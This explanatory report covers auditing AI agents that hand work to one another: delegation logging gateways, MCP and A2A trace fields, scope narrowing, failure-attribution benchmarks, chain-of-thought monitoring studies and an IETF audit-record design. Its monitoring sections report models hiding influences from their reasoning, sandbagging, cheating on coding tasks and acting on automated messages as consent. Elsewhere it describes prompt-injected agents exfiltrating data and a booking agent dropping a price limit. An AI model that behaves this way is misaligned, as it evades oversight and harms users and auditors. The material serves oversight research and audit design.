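The gateway sits between the agent and its tools. When somebody delegates a job, the gateway checks who they are and creates an identifier linked to that person. It attaches the identifier to every call that follows, including calls by sub-agents. It also translates each tool's operations into the common terms. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it as unbound or unknown, so that an auditor can tell a call that nobody delegated from one whose identifier went missing.

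The common terms begin with four verbs: read, write, share and invoke. Downloading a file counts as reading, and adding a collaborator to a document counts as sharing. The gateway chooses the verb from the name of the operation and the type of resource, so it needs neither the agent's prompts nor the contents of its messages. This makes CIM compatible with a hidden method. If the booking agency ran such a gateway, its record of the ticket purchase might look like this, with invented values:

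```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:03Z",
  "event_id": "ev-208",
  "delegation_id": "del-72",
  "delegation_parent_id": "del-71",
  "principal": { "user_id": "traveller-88" },
  "agent": { "agent_id": "agency-booking-agent" },
  "tool": { "name": "airline", "operation": "tickets.purchase" },
  "action": { "semantic": "invoke", "outcome": "success" }
}
```

An auditor can see that the agency's agent bought the ticket under delegation 72, which came from delegation 71, and that both go back to the traveller. But the minimal format has no field for the limit of 150 euros, so the auditor can't tell from the record whether the agent stayed within its authority. The verbs are also coarse, so reserving a seat and charging a card would probably both count as "invoke", and only the optional operation name would distinguish them.

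CIM suits a single organisation that can route all its agents through gateways it controls. In the flight example, the airline would have to trust an identifier created by the agency's gateway, and the agency would have to trust one created by the traveller's gateway. Mishra and Sharad do not test such an arrangement. The IETF draft on auditing delegation proposes linked records for chains that cross company boundaries.

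### What the evaluation measured

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents doing three kinds of work, with 3,000 runs of each. They tried to sort the events into delegations without a delegation identifier. One method grouped events by trace, another by how close together in time they happened, and a third by a combination of trace, session, time, user and tool. Between 60% and 80% of events had a trace identifier.

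Each cell in the table gives the median number of groupings that fit the log, and then the median share of a delegation's events that the method found.

| Kind of work | By trace | By time | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reading across tools | 1; 6% | 169; 100% | 1,543; 100% |
| Several agents, with re-delegation | 1; 100% | 10,856; 100% | 107,718; 100% |
| Retries and changes of plan | 1; 4% | 130; 100% | 1,107; 100% |

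On these figures, grouping by trace gives a single answer that usually leaves out most of a delegation, while the other methods find everything but leave hundreds or thousands of possible groupings. However, the paper's discussion of the results contradicts its table. The discussion attributes the figure of 10,856 to grouping by trace. It also says that the combined method found only 79% of events in the worst 5% of parallel-reading cases, but the table lists that result under grouping by time. The figures for individual methods are unreliable until this is corrected.

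The shares of 100% are also less impressive than they look, because they count the events a method found but not the events it wrongly included. A method that put the whole log into one group would always score 100%.

CIM produces one grouping and finds every event, but Mishra and Sharad say this is true by construction. The gateway supplies the delegation identifiers, and the results are scored against the gateway's own record. The perfect score covers only events that pass through the gateway, which was set to cover 80% of calls in the simulation. The experiment can measure only how badly the alternatives do, and it left out the most serious alternative, an identifier that every agent passes on.

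The test with several agents is the closest to a handoff, but it kept each delegation in a single connected trace, so it did not include the broken traces that a chain of companies is likely to produce. In the other two tests, the median delegation was spread over 35 unconnected parts in one and 55 in the other.

In a separate deployment that ran real tool calls and produced about 70,000 events, CIM added little overhead, with 247 more bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds of delay for 95% of calls. By the authors' count, an analyst needs one to three steps to answer a typical question with CIM and six to 14 without it, though the searches ran no faster.

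### What the gateway leaves out

CIM does not record intent. If a malicious document tricks an agent into sending out a confidential file, CIM records the action under the user's delegation, because the agent used that authority. An auditor who relied only on this record might blame the user for something the user never wanted.

The record can still show when an agent's work spreads beyond its usual range. Mishra and Sharad describe a user who asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales figures, then a table of employees' pay, and then posts a detailed breakdown to a large Slack channel. With CIM, all of these events appear under one delegation, so an analyst can see that the agent moved to a new kind of sensitive data without new approval. The analyst would still have to determine whether that was an error, an attack or a reasonable reading of the request.

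Actions that bypass the gateway leave no record. An auditor can compare the list of tools an agent was supposed to use with the tools that produced events, but a tool with no events may be one the agent didn't need. The comparison is more reliable if the operator's network blocks every other route to the tools. Someone could also hide a large job by splitting it into many small delegations. Each event records the person behind it, so an auditor could add the delegations together.

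### What current standards record

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common names for steps such as calling a model, running a tool or invoking an agent. These conventions are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 began to distinguish between client and internal agent invocations. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

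The conventions include an agent's identifier, name and version. TinyFish points out in a commentary that a developer can use these to see which software ran, but an auditor wants to know who authorised it and under what limits. Developers can attach a delegation identifier to an OpenTelemetry trace as extra data, but other companies' software will not be able to interpret it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions in its version of 28 July 2026, according to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so an auditor can no longer group calls by MCP's session identifier. Each request now carries the name and version of the client software instead. A server that needs to connect several calls can issue its own handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model includes in later calls.

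The same version fixes the names of three fields for passing on trace data. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, they let a trace follow a call from the user's application through the MCP server to whatever systems the server uses. One of the fields, called baggage, can hold extra data, including a delegation identifier:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01",
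  "baggage": "delegation_id=del-71"
}
```

The name "delegation_id" is invented for this report. Baggage can carry an identifier but can't prove that it is genuine, because baggage is ordinary text that any program along the way can change.

In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe wrote on 30 September that MCP has better access control than before but no built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism of logging is fair, since the July version deprecates MCP's own logging feature and refers developers to OpenTelemetry or plain error output. Duraphe overlooks the new trace fields, but those fields only carry a trace from one system to the next and do not require anyone to keep it.

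Version 1.0 of A2A can group related tasks under a context identifier, but a re-delegated task still starts as a new task on another company's server. The companies in a chain could put a delegation identifier in the optional metadata, or send trace data alongside the messages, but they would have to agree among themselves on what either one means. So with any of these three standards, a company can keep a complete log of calls without recording which delegation each call belonged to.

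### Narrowing authority at each hop

Some researchers would enforce the limits of a delegation as well as record them, by making each agent in a chain pass on no more authority than it received. In Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, an agent's scope consists of permitted resources R, permitted actions A, permitted classes of data D and prohibited combinations of actions X. When one agent delegates to another, their scopes combine as

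S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

An agent that takes over a task may do only what both its own scope and the delegating agent's scope permit, and it is bound by the prohibitions in both. Suppose a traveller's agent may search for fares and buy tickets, and the agency's agent may normally search, buy and send marketing emails. While it works for this traveller, the agency's agent may search and buy but not send marketing emails.

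Muruaga tested 99 chains of two to eight hops, and the system allowed or refused every action as intended. In simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, he also inserted an attacker's tool call into the agent's work to simulate a hijacked model. Attempts to steal data or money succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the system and never with it. Attempts to tamper with records such as calendars and scheduled payments still succeeded 12.1% of the time, down from 90.5%. With the system, the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. The protection also depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations. In another test, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%.

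Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, measured how far damage could spread from a hijacked sub-agent. Across 2,000 random scenarios, a sub-agent that inherited its parent's full credential could perform all 8,100 available actions, while one with a narrowed credential could perform an average of 1.5. This mostly confirms that the program applies its own narrowing rule, since the simulation gave each sub-agent a small task and used no live model. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells this kind of protection, and they have not released their code. They also found that MCP's authorisation rules do not narrow authority at each handoff or trace it back through a chain of agents to a person.

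Narrowed credentials would give an auditor better evidence than a delegation field alone, because the agent can't act without a credential. In Dantuluri and Sundi's design, every call passes through a broker that checks the credential and writes the chain of delegations to a log. Muruaga's system doesn't carry out an action if it can't save the record. Both designs rely on infrastructure that every party trusts, which is easier to arrange inside one company than between a traveller, an agency and an airline.

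Neither design would necessarily have stopped the business-class ticket. Muruaga leaves other software to check individual values such as price, so buying a ticket for 640 euros would count as a permitted purchase. His system can require a person to approve actions that are hard to undo, and it ties the approval to the exact action and its arguments. That would have caught the non-cancellable ticket if whoever set up the system had rated such purchases as risky enough.

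## Whether seeing the other agent's reasoning improves oversight

If the booking agency opened its agent's internal trace, the traveller could also see the model's chain of thought and the input to each step, such as the agent's prompt, the fares it had found and the messages it had received. Researchers have mostly tested the usefulness of each separately, the inputs in experiments on finding the cause of a failure and the chain of thought in experiments on monitoring.

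### Finding the agent and step at fault

In failure attribution, a judge, usually a language model, reads the log of a failed job and names the agent responsible and the step where the job went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for testing such judges that contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems to answer particular questions. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-designed team of five agents.

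A failed run often contains several mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues look for the decisive one. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

where τ is the actual run and τ(i,t) is the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. If there are several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts. In the flight example, the agency's omission of the price limit is decisive if the airline's agent would have respected the limit.

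Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled these by discussion. Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to make the same judgements in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages its accuracy over both types of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

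| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best scores, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o compare the agents, but it still found the decisive step less often than chance. On Magentic-One's longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

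The judge was more useful across many failures than on a single one. Across all the failures, all three methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made the most decisive errors. A company that uses the same agents every day could use this result to decide which one to repair, but a traveller with a single ticket needs a reliable verdict on one failure.

GPT-4o is now an old model. In *DeFA* (2026), a simple baseline that reads the Who&When logs one step at a time found the exact step in 22.3% to 27.2% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%. It named the right agent in 41.3% to 46.7%. *DeFA* uses this baseline for comparison, so its scores don't show the limit of what current judges can do.

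Judges do much better on some newer tests. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators took successful runs, inserted a known error into each, and kept those that then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution is nearly saturated on the single-agent runs, so it tests only on runs with several agents. But in a single-agent run only one agent could be at fault, and an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one.

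High scores can also come from the way a dataset is built. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a judge can gain accuracy by picking the position where the labelled step usually appears, without understanding the failure. It therefore counts only the improvement over a baseline that uses position. Many datasets also assume one clear root cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead collects labels from several expert perspectives, because people can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure.

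### What a fuller log adds

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse a judge performs when part of the log is missing. Its dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three systems, including Magentic-One. A program recorded every call to a language model, with the exact input the model received. The logs also include metadata, meaning each agent's prompts and tools, as well as the system's design and code.

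The researchers then removed the inputs, the metadata or both. The judge in this comparison was an agent that could search the log for the parts it needed.

| What the judge could read | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| Log without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Log without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Seeing the full log raised the judge's accuracy by 12 percentage points in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and by 13 in identifying the step. Chen and colleagues describe the second gain as 76%, which is relative to the low starting score. Letting the judge rerun parts of the failed job raised step accuracy a little further, to 33%, so even with every input it still named the wrong step two times out of three.

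The researchers did not remove the reasoning and measure the loss, so this experiment is not evidence about chains of thought. Chen and colleagues say it matters most that the log records the information each agent had when it made a decision. Earlier datasets sometimes included fragments of reasoning but left out the prompt and the messages the agent could see. If the agency's agent never received the price limit, its input shows this directly, while its reasoning might never mention price.

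There is fairly good evidence that a provider's prompts and inputs help an investigator find a fault, especially the exact step where it occurred. A client already has some of that material, because its own request is one of the inputs. The provider keeps the rest, such as the agency's standing instructions and the fares its agent had found.

TraceElephant also bases blame on the agents' duties. If a later agent is responsible for catching an earlier agent's error and misses it, the later agent gets the blame. Under that rule, if the agency's agent had to check every ticket against the request, it would be at fault for the business-class ticket even if the airline's agent chose the cabin. The terms of the handoff can show who had to check the ticket, but neither agent's reasoning is a reliable source for this.

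### Monitoring with and without the chain of thought

Other experiments test the chain of thought directly. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues published OpenAI's evaluation suite for monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect a particular behaviour from the information it is given. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. The researchers compare the monitor's answers with labels from a separate grader.

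OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this suite to monitors with three levels of access. One monitor reads the inputs and the chain of thought. Another reads the inputs, the tool calls, their results and the final output, but not the chain of thought. The third reads everything.

The suite contains three kinds of question. The first is whether a deliberate change to the model's situation, such as giving it a hint, influenced its answer. The second is which steps the model took to solve a problem that has only a few valid solutions. The third is about a property of the result that the researchers can measure independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

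OpenAI scores the monitors with g-mean², which is essentially the share of real cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases.

OpenAI reports that monitors that could read a model's chain of thought did substantially better than those that could see only its actions, as Guan and colleagues had found earlier. Monitors also generally did better when the model wrote more reasoning. The comparison covers both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the advantage of reading the reasoning has lasted through several generations of models.

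The size of that advantage varies. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call the advantage "uplift" and recommend that developers report it for every major model. OpenAI first reported uplift in a standard model release with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published comparisons. The three companies use different tasks, conditions and measures, so their results can't give a single figure for how much seeing the reasoning helps.

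How much a monitor gains from seeing an agent's reasoning also depends on the type of misconduct. According to OpenAI, highly destructive actions are usually obvious, so a monitor can flag them without seeing the reasoning. Actions are much less informative when an honest mistake and a deliberate one look the same. For example, a model that does badly on a safety test may be unable to do better or may be underperforming on purpose, and its answers alone may not show which.

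The same OpenAI document describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In simulated security exercises, Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). A log of actions would show the request, the reply and what Astra did next, but not whether Astra had mistaken the reply for a person's consent. In some cases, Astra's reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated.

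That rules out one innocent explanation, but not all of them. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions.

### Measuring an influence the agent may not mention

Many of these tests measure whether a monitor can tell that something in the input changed the outcome. The same question arises with commissions in the flight example. Suppose the agency's agent chooses a commission-paying fare in 20% of runs, and in 80% after the agency instructs it to prefer such fares. Some of those choices would have happened without the instruction, so a fair test shouldn't require the monitor to attribute all of them to it.

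Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score that allows for this. Let X = 1 when the instruction is present, Y = 1 when the agent chooses the commission fare, and Z = 1 when the monitor attributes the choice to the instruction. The smallest share of choices that the instruction must have caused is

R = [P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0)] / P(Y=1 | X=1)

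and the monitorability score is

min(P(Z=1 | X=1, Y=1) / R, 1)

Here, R is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.75. If the monitor attributes 45% of the commission choices to the instruction, the score is 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6, which means the monitor missed a good part of the influence shown by the comparison.

A high score can still mislead. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) notes that a model could get a perfect score on a similar measure by listing every feature of the problem as an influence. A reader would find the commission in the list but would not learn that it determined the outcome.

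### When stated reasoning leaves out the cause

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that actually produced the answer. Monitorability is a narrower, more practical property that requires only enough evidence for a monitor to detect the behaviour in question. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes both from consistency, which is whether the final answer matches the reasoning. A model would be inconsistent if, for example, it planned a safe response and then gave a harmful one.

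Davies and Bearman describe three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. It may need the extra computation that writing provides, although the words do not describe that computation. Or the text may carry information in a form that readers do not notice.

Researchers need a different test for each problem. They can plant a clue that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. They can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse, which it should if the model relies on the text. They can also reword the reasoning while keeping its meaning. A drop in performance would then suggest that the exact wording carried information beyond that meaning. Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports a full set of these tests.

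*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* found that monitoring sometimes failed even when models needed to write down their reasoning to finish a difficult task. This challenges the hopeful argument that models can't hide such reasoning. The cause of the failures is still unclear, and the models had at most 31 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems.

The leading systems are also becoming harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. The decrease appeared even in ordinary tests, where nobody had asked the model to avoid detection. Most of it came from shorter chains of thought, some almost empty, that omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote longer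 chains of thought.

It remained in a few tests. In one, on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion. This kind of failure is the most troublesome for the traveller, because the agency could give a long and sensible explanation for buying business class without mentioning the commission that tipped the choice.

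Astra can also do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only its actions. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains, so readers can trust that reasoning less. This control does not prove concealment, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions.

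Some commentators have suspected that a looped design explains Astra's increase in control. In a looped design, text passes through the same layers of a model several times, which lets the model compute more before it writes anything. Wang and colleagues tested the idea on small, openly available models. When they told one model to conceal a clue, doubling its loops from four to eight reduced its monitorability on logic problems from 77.9% to 41.8%. Five of the eight kinds of task showed no such decline, and looped models were not consistently less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra is looped, and says it is quite confident that changes to the architecture do not explain the increase in control.

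Astra's actions became easier to read at the same time. Monitors that couldn't see its reasoning scored higher on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But monitors that could see everything generally scored lower on Astra, so its clearer actions did not make up for its weaker reasoning.

### What carries over to another company's agent

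In nearly all these experiments, the researchers had the agents' logs without having to ask a supplier for them. Even OpenAI's action-only monitor could read every tool call and its result. The experiments therefore measure what reasoning adds to a detailed record of actions, and an A2A client normally has neither.

It is better to ask for a record of the other agent's actions before asking for its reasoning. The detector in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* used only such a record, and a provider can share one while revealing less of its method.

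Results from failure attribution transfer poorly to a client overseeing another agent. Chen and colleagues say that logs containing only outputs may suit the study of agents on external platforms. If so, a client would be closer to the 54% and 17% in their table than to the scores for the full log. But those outputs came from every agent in the system, while a client sees only what its direct partner sends. The judges also knew that each run had failed, which a client may not know. For example, a traveller who receives an economy ticket for 149 euros may never learn that the agency skipped a seat at 90 euros.

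However, a client rarely needs to know exactly which step went wrong. Once the messages show that the agency dropped the price limit, the agency can look for the faulty step itself.

The tests for hidden influences are harder to reproduce from outside the agency. They require running the agency's agent with and without the commission instruction, which requires access to the prompt and permission to change it. A client could compare many bookings instead, but the fares, dates and travellers would also differ.

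Another obstacle is that a client may get only a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text, and the summary could omit the one sentence that matters. Even specialist evaluators can lack access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

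Disclosure could also change what the reasoning contains. If customers choose agents partly by reading their chains of thought, providers have a reason to train agents to produce reasoning that looks careful and honest, which is the kind of training OpenAI wanted to avoid with o1-preview. None of the experiments tested a provider that defended itself against a refund claim by selecting or editing the reasoning it handed over.

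### Motives, mistakes and approvals

Seeing an agent's reasoning helps oversight most when its messages and actions fit several motives, as with the dropped price limit. If the chain of thought weighs the 150-euro limit and then sets it aside, the agent probably did not drop it by accident. If the chain of thought never mentions the limit, the agent may have overlooked it or may have had a motive it left unstated.

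An apparent admission in an agent's reasoning is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one, but investigators should still check whether the agent followed through. In OpenAI's tests, monitors sometimes flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for cheating on a coding task because its reasoning contained suspicious shortcuts that it later reversed.

When the motive is the company's, the agent's prompt is usually better evidence of it than the agent's reasoning. An instruction to favour fares that pay commission shows what a travel agency wanted, whether or not its model mentions the instruction. The reasoning shows at most how the model responded to it.

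Reasoning is weak evidence of what an agent did, which is why iCORE excludes it. A model can plan a search it never runs.

Reasoning also cannot establish whose authority the agent had. One group of OpenAI's tests checked whether a monitor could tell if a model had obtained a user's confirmation before acting. The monitor that read only the chain of thought was sometimes wrong because the user had given approval in a later message that the monitor couldn't see. If the agency's agent had written "the traveller has agreed to 640 euros", the sentence would show what the model had concluded, but an auditor would still need to see the traveller's approval.

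## Whether a method can be secret from the client and open to an auditor

A company can keep its accounts secret from competitors and still show them to an auditor, who publishes an opinion without publishing the accounts. A booking agency could treat its agent's method the same way, keeping its prompts from the traveller and showing an independent auditor only as much as a dispute required.

In the IETF draft that the flight example comes from, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an architecture for audits across companies. An auditor would collect records from every party in a chain, join them by a shared identifier, and compare what the user wanted with what each agent passed on and did. The draft uses placeholder field names and leaves the exact record formats to later specifications.

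### The four record types

An Interaction Record captures what a person tells an agent and what the agent answers, including requests, approvals and refusals. It can also hold the conversation between two agents. An Action Record captures an effect on another system, such as a purchase, at the point where that system carries it out.

A Delegation Record states who gave authority to whom, what it covers and its limits. An Authorization Transition Record documents a change in what an agent may do, for example when a person approves a larger purchase or a permission expires.

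Auditors need this last type because permissions change while an agent works. Suppose an agent has a spending limit of 150 euros at 9:00 and its user raises it to 700 euros at 9:20. A purchase of 640 euros breaks the limit at 9:14 but not at 9:25. By replaying the transitions in order, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do when it acted.

Every record includes the identifier of the whole job, a reference to the previous event, the party that acted and, where relevant, the party it acted for. These fields let an auditor connect actions to authority, which Mishra and Sharad showed can't be done reliably from ordinary logs.

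None of the four types requires an agent's reasoning. An Interaction Record may include it if the model makes it available, but the records can be compared without it.

Each party records its own behaviour. The traveller's software records what the traveller asked for, the agents record what they delegated, and the airline's system records what it sold. No single observer could easily record all of this, since each company controls only its own software. Separate records also let an auditor check one party's account against another's. A service is supposed to record the request it received, whatever the agent later reports having sent.

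In the draft's overview, external services produce "Service Records", which are not among the four record types. They fit best as Action Records, because both describe events where an action took effect.

### Finding the party at fault

Suppose the traveller's agent, the agency and the airline all use this architecture. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe only the problem of the unwanted ticket, so the records below are invented to show how an audit might go.

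| Who produces it | Record type | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's software | Interaction | Request for a cheap flight from Hamburg to Lisbon |
| Traveller's software | Authorization transition | Permission for the agent to buy one ticket |
| Traveller's agent | Delegation | To the agency's agent: book the flight for at most €150 |
| Agency's agent | Delegation | To the airline's agent: book the flight, no price limit |
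| Airline's reservation system | Action | Non-cancellable business-class seat sold for €640 |

In shortened form, the traveller's agent might produce this Delegation Record:

```json
{
  "event_id": "del-1",
  "trace_id": "trace-lis",
  "parent_id": "int-1",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "traveller-agent" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "agency-agent" },
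  "scope": ["flight.book"],
  "constraints": { "max_price_eur": 150 }
}
```

The agency's agent produces the next one:

```json
{
  "event_id": "del-2",
  "trace_id": "trace-lis",
  "parent_id": "del-1",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "agency-agent" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "airline-agent" },
  "scope": ["flight.book"],
  "constraints": {}
}
```

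The auditor collects everything marked `trace-lis` and works along the chain:

1. The traveller asked for a cheap flight, and the traveller's agent set a limit of 150 euros. If that is a fair reading of "cheap" on this route, the traveller's agent did its job.
2. The limit appears in `del-1` but not in `del-2`, so the agency's agent passed on wider authority than it had received.
3. The airline's agent had permission to book a seat at any price, and it booked one.
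4. No Authorization Transition Record shows the traveller agreeing to pay more.

The agency is at fault. The traveller's agent would be at fault if `del-1` had contained no limit, and the airline would be if `del-2` had contained one. The auditor has read the traveller's request but none of the standing instructions that the three companies gave their agents. The agency's motive is unknown, but the traveller can claim a refund without knowing it.

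A dishonest agency could write a limit into `del-2` that it never sent. The airline's record of the request would then contradict the agency's. The auditor would know that one of the records was false, though not immediately which. Signatures would help, because an airline that kept the agency's signed request could show that it contained no limit.

An audit like this helps the traveller get a refund, but it comes too late to warn them or stop the purchase. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their architecture as a way to establish afterwards what happened, and they leave its use for live enforcement out of scope.

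The traveller's own records can also be wrong. An Interaction Record might show an approval that the agent gave itself using the traveller's login. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of iProov, a face-verification company, warns that a password or passkey can't show whether a person or an agent approved something. iProov has released open-source software that asks for a live face scan before an important approval. The scan would give an auditor better evidence of consent to a 640-euro ticket, but it would be a nuisance for small purchases.

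### Why the agent should not keep its own record

If the agency stores its agent's records on its own server, it can edit them after the traveller complains. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want an auditing service that is separate from the agent. The service puts the records into a standard form, signs them with its own key and registers them with a transparency log. An agent's own records can still help its developers find bugs, but an outsider has no reason to treat them as proof.

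They also allow a cheaper arrangement in which each company runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the company it is dealing with. The agency could still edit its own copy, but not the one the traveller's side already holds. This requires more trust than an independent store, because the two companies control both copies and could agree on a false story.

Separate storage leaves two questions open, and the draft uses different tools to answer them. The first is whether the record was authentic when it was made. Attestation addresses this with signed evidence of what software was running and how it was configured. In the stronger forms, a chip computes and signs a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. A verifier then compares this hash with that of the approved version. In the weakest form, the agent signs a statement about itself.

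Whether the record existed at a given time, with the same contents as now, is a matter for the transparency log. Such logs commonly combine the fingerprints of their records in a tree. With four records, whose fingerprints are h₁ to h₄, the top of the tree is

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

where H is the function that computes a fingerprint. The log signs the root. To prove that the third record is in the log, its operator needs to supply only h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), from which anyone holding the record can recompute the root. The proof grows slowly, so a log of a million records needs only about 20 fingerprints for each proof. Changing the record changes the root, and the log can't disown a root that it has already signed and others have kept.

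The two tools catch different kinds of cheating. If the agency adds a price limit to `del-2` after the complaint, its fingerprint will no longer match the one in the log, but attestation from the time of the booking would look normal. If the agency instead modifies its recording software to invent a limit from the start, the log will contain a false record, but attestation could reveal the modified software. Neither tool helps if approved software receives false information and records it correctly.

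Omissions are a separate problem, because a log can't prove that an unregistered record ever existed. References between records can help identify omissions. If the airline's record lists `del-2` as its parent and nobody can produce `del-2`, the auditor knows which record is missing and which company should have it. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want missing attestations noted in the record, since an auditor may want to know why they are missing.

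A log operator could cheat too, by showing one history to the agency and another to the auditor. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records with several logs and checking that they agree. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial product, Traefik's Sovereign Trust Plane, that uses outside witnesses for the same purpose. The product registers fingerprints of a gateway's logs while the contents stay in the customer's storage. According to Traefik, a witness can detect a rewritten or shortened history even if the operator controls the log and its signing key.

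That protection doesn't stop an operator from falsifying an entry before a witness has seen the history. These are also the vendor's claims about its own product. Traefik acknowledges that a full investigation needs business records from other applications, since the gateway records the call that moves money but not everything that follows from it.

### Keeping the contents secret

Records of this kind may contain the traveller's personal details, the agency's negotiated fares and any reasoning that the model exposes. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose several ways to limit who can read the records.

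One way to keep a method secret from the client but open to an auditor is to register only a hash of the record. The agency keeps the full record on its own server and sends the hash to the public log. During a dispute, it gives the record to the auditor, who recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the one in the log. Anyone reading the log can see that the agency registered something at a certain time, but not what it registered.

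A hash alone gives poor protection to short or predictable contents. If the traveller's agent registered only the hash of its price limit, the agency could compute the hashes of every whole number from 1 to 1,000 and find the one that matches. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this. With r as the random number, the agent registers

H(150, r)

and later reveals both 150 and r to the auditor. The traveller could use this to prove that the limit existed before the purchase without revealing it to the agency during the negotiation.

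Hash-only records are useful only if someone keeps the contents. If the agency deletes `del-2`, the hash proves that a record existed but can't restore it. The architecture therefore needs a rule on how long companies must keep records and what an auditor may infer when one disappears. The draft leaves retention to future guidance.

Another method is to encrypt parts of a record so that only a named auditor can read them. The draft suggests this for tool results that a record must contain in full, and for the identifiers that link records. The agency could pass the airline an encrypted identifier that the airline stores but can't read. The difficulty is that the parties have to choose the auditor before anything has gone wrong. They could name an industry body in their contract, but a traveller who distrusts that body would have to persuade the companies to release the contents some other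 way.

The third method hides the earlier part of the delegation chain. A chain that travels with the request shows every later company who took part earlier. The airline might learn which traveller, personal agent and agency were behind a booking, and could use this to profile customers. Before passing the request on, the agency can replace the earlier part of the chain with an opaque identifier, such as `x7f3`, and record what it stands for in its audit store. An auditor who finds `x7f3` in the airline's records can ask the agency whom it represents.

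This hides the client from the subcontractor, but the provider still may not conceal from the client that it passed the work on, because its Delegation Record has to name the recipient. The auditor depends on the agency to translate the identifier. If the agency refuses, the traveller's software may have its own record of the request, but in a longer chain the auditor could be unable to trace the request past that point.

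Even if companies can't read the contents of the records, a shared identifier lets them see that several requests belong to one job, and references to earlier events show roughly how large and complicated the job is. Using a different identifier for each service would prevent some of this, but two services could then not match their records without help.

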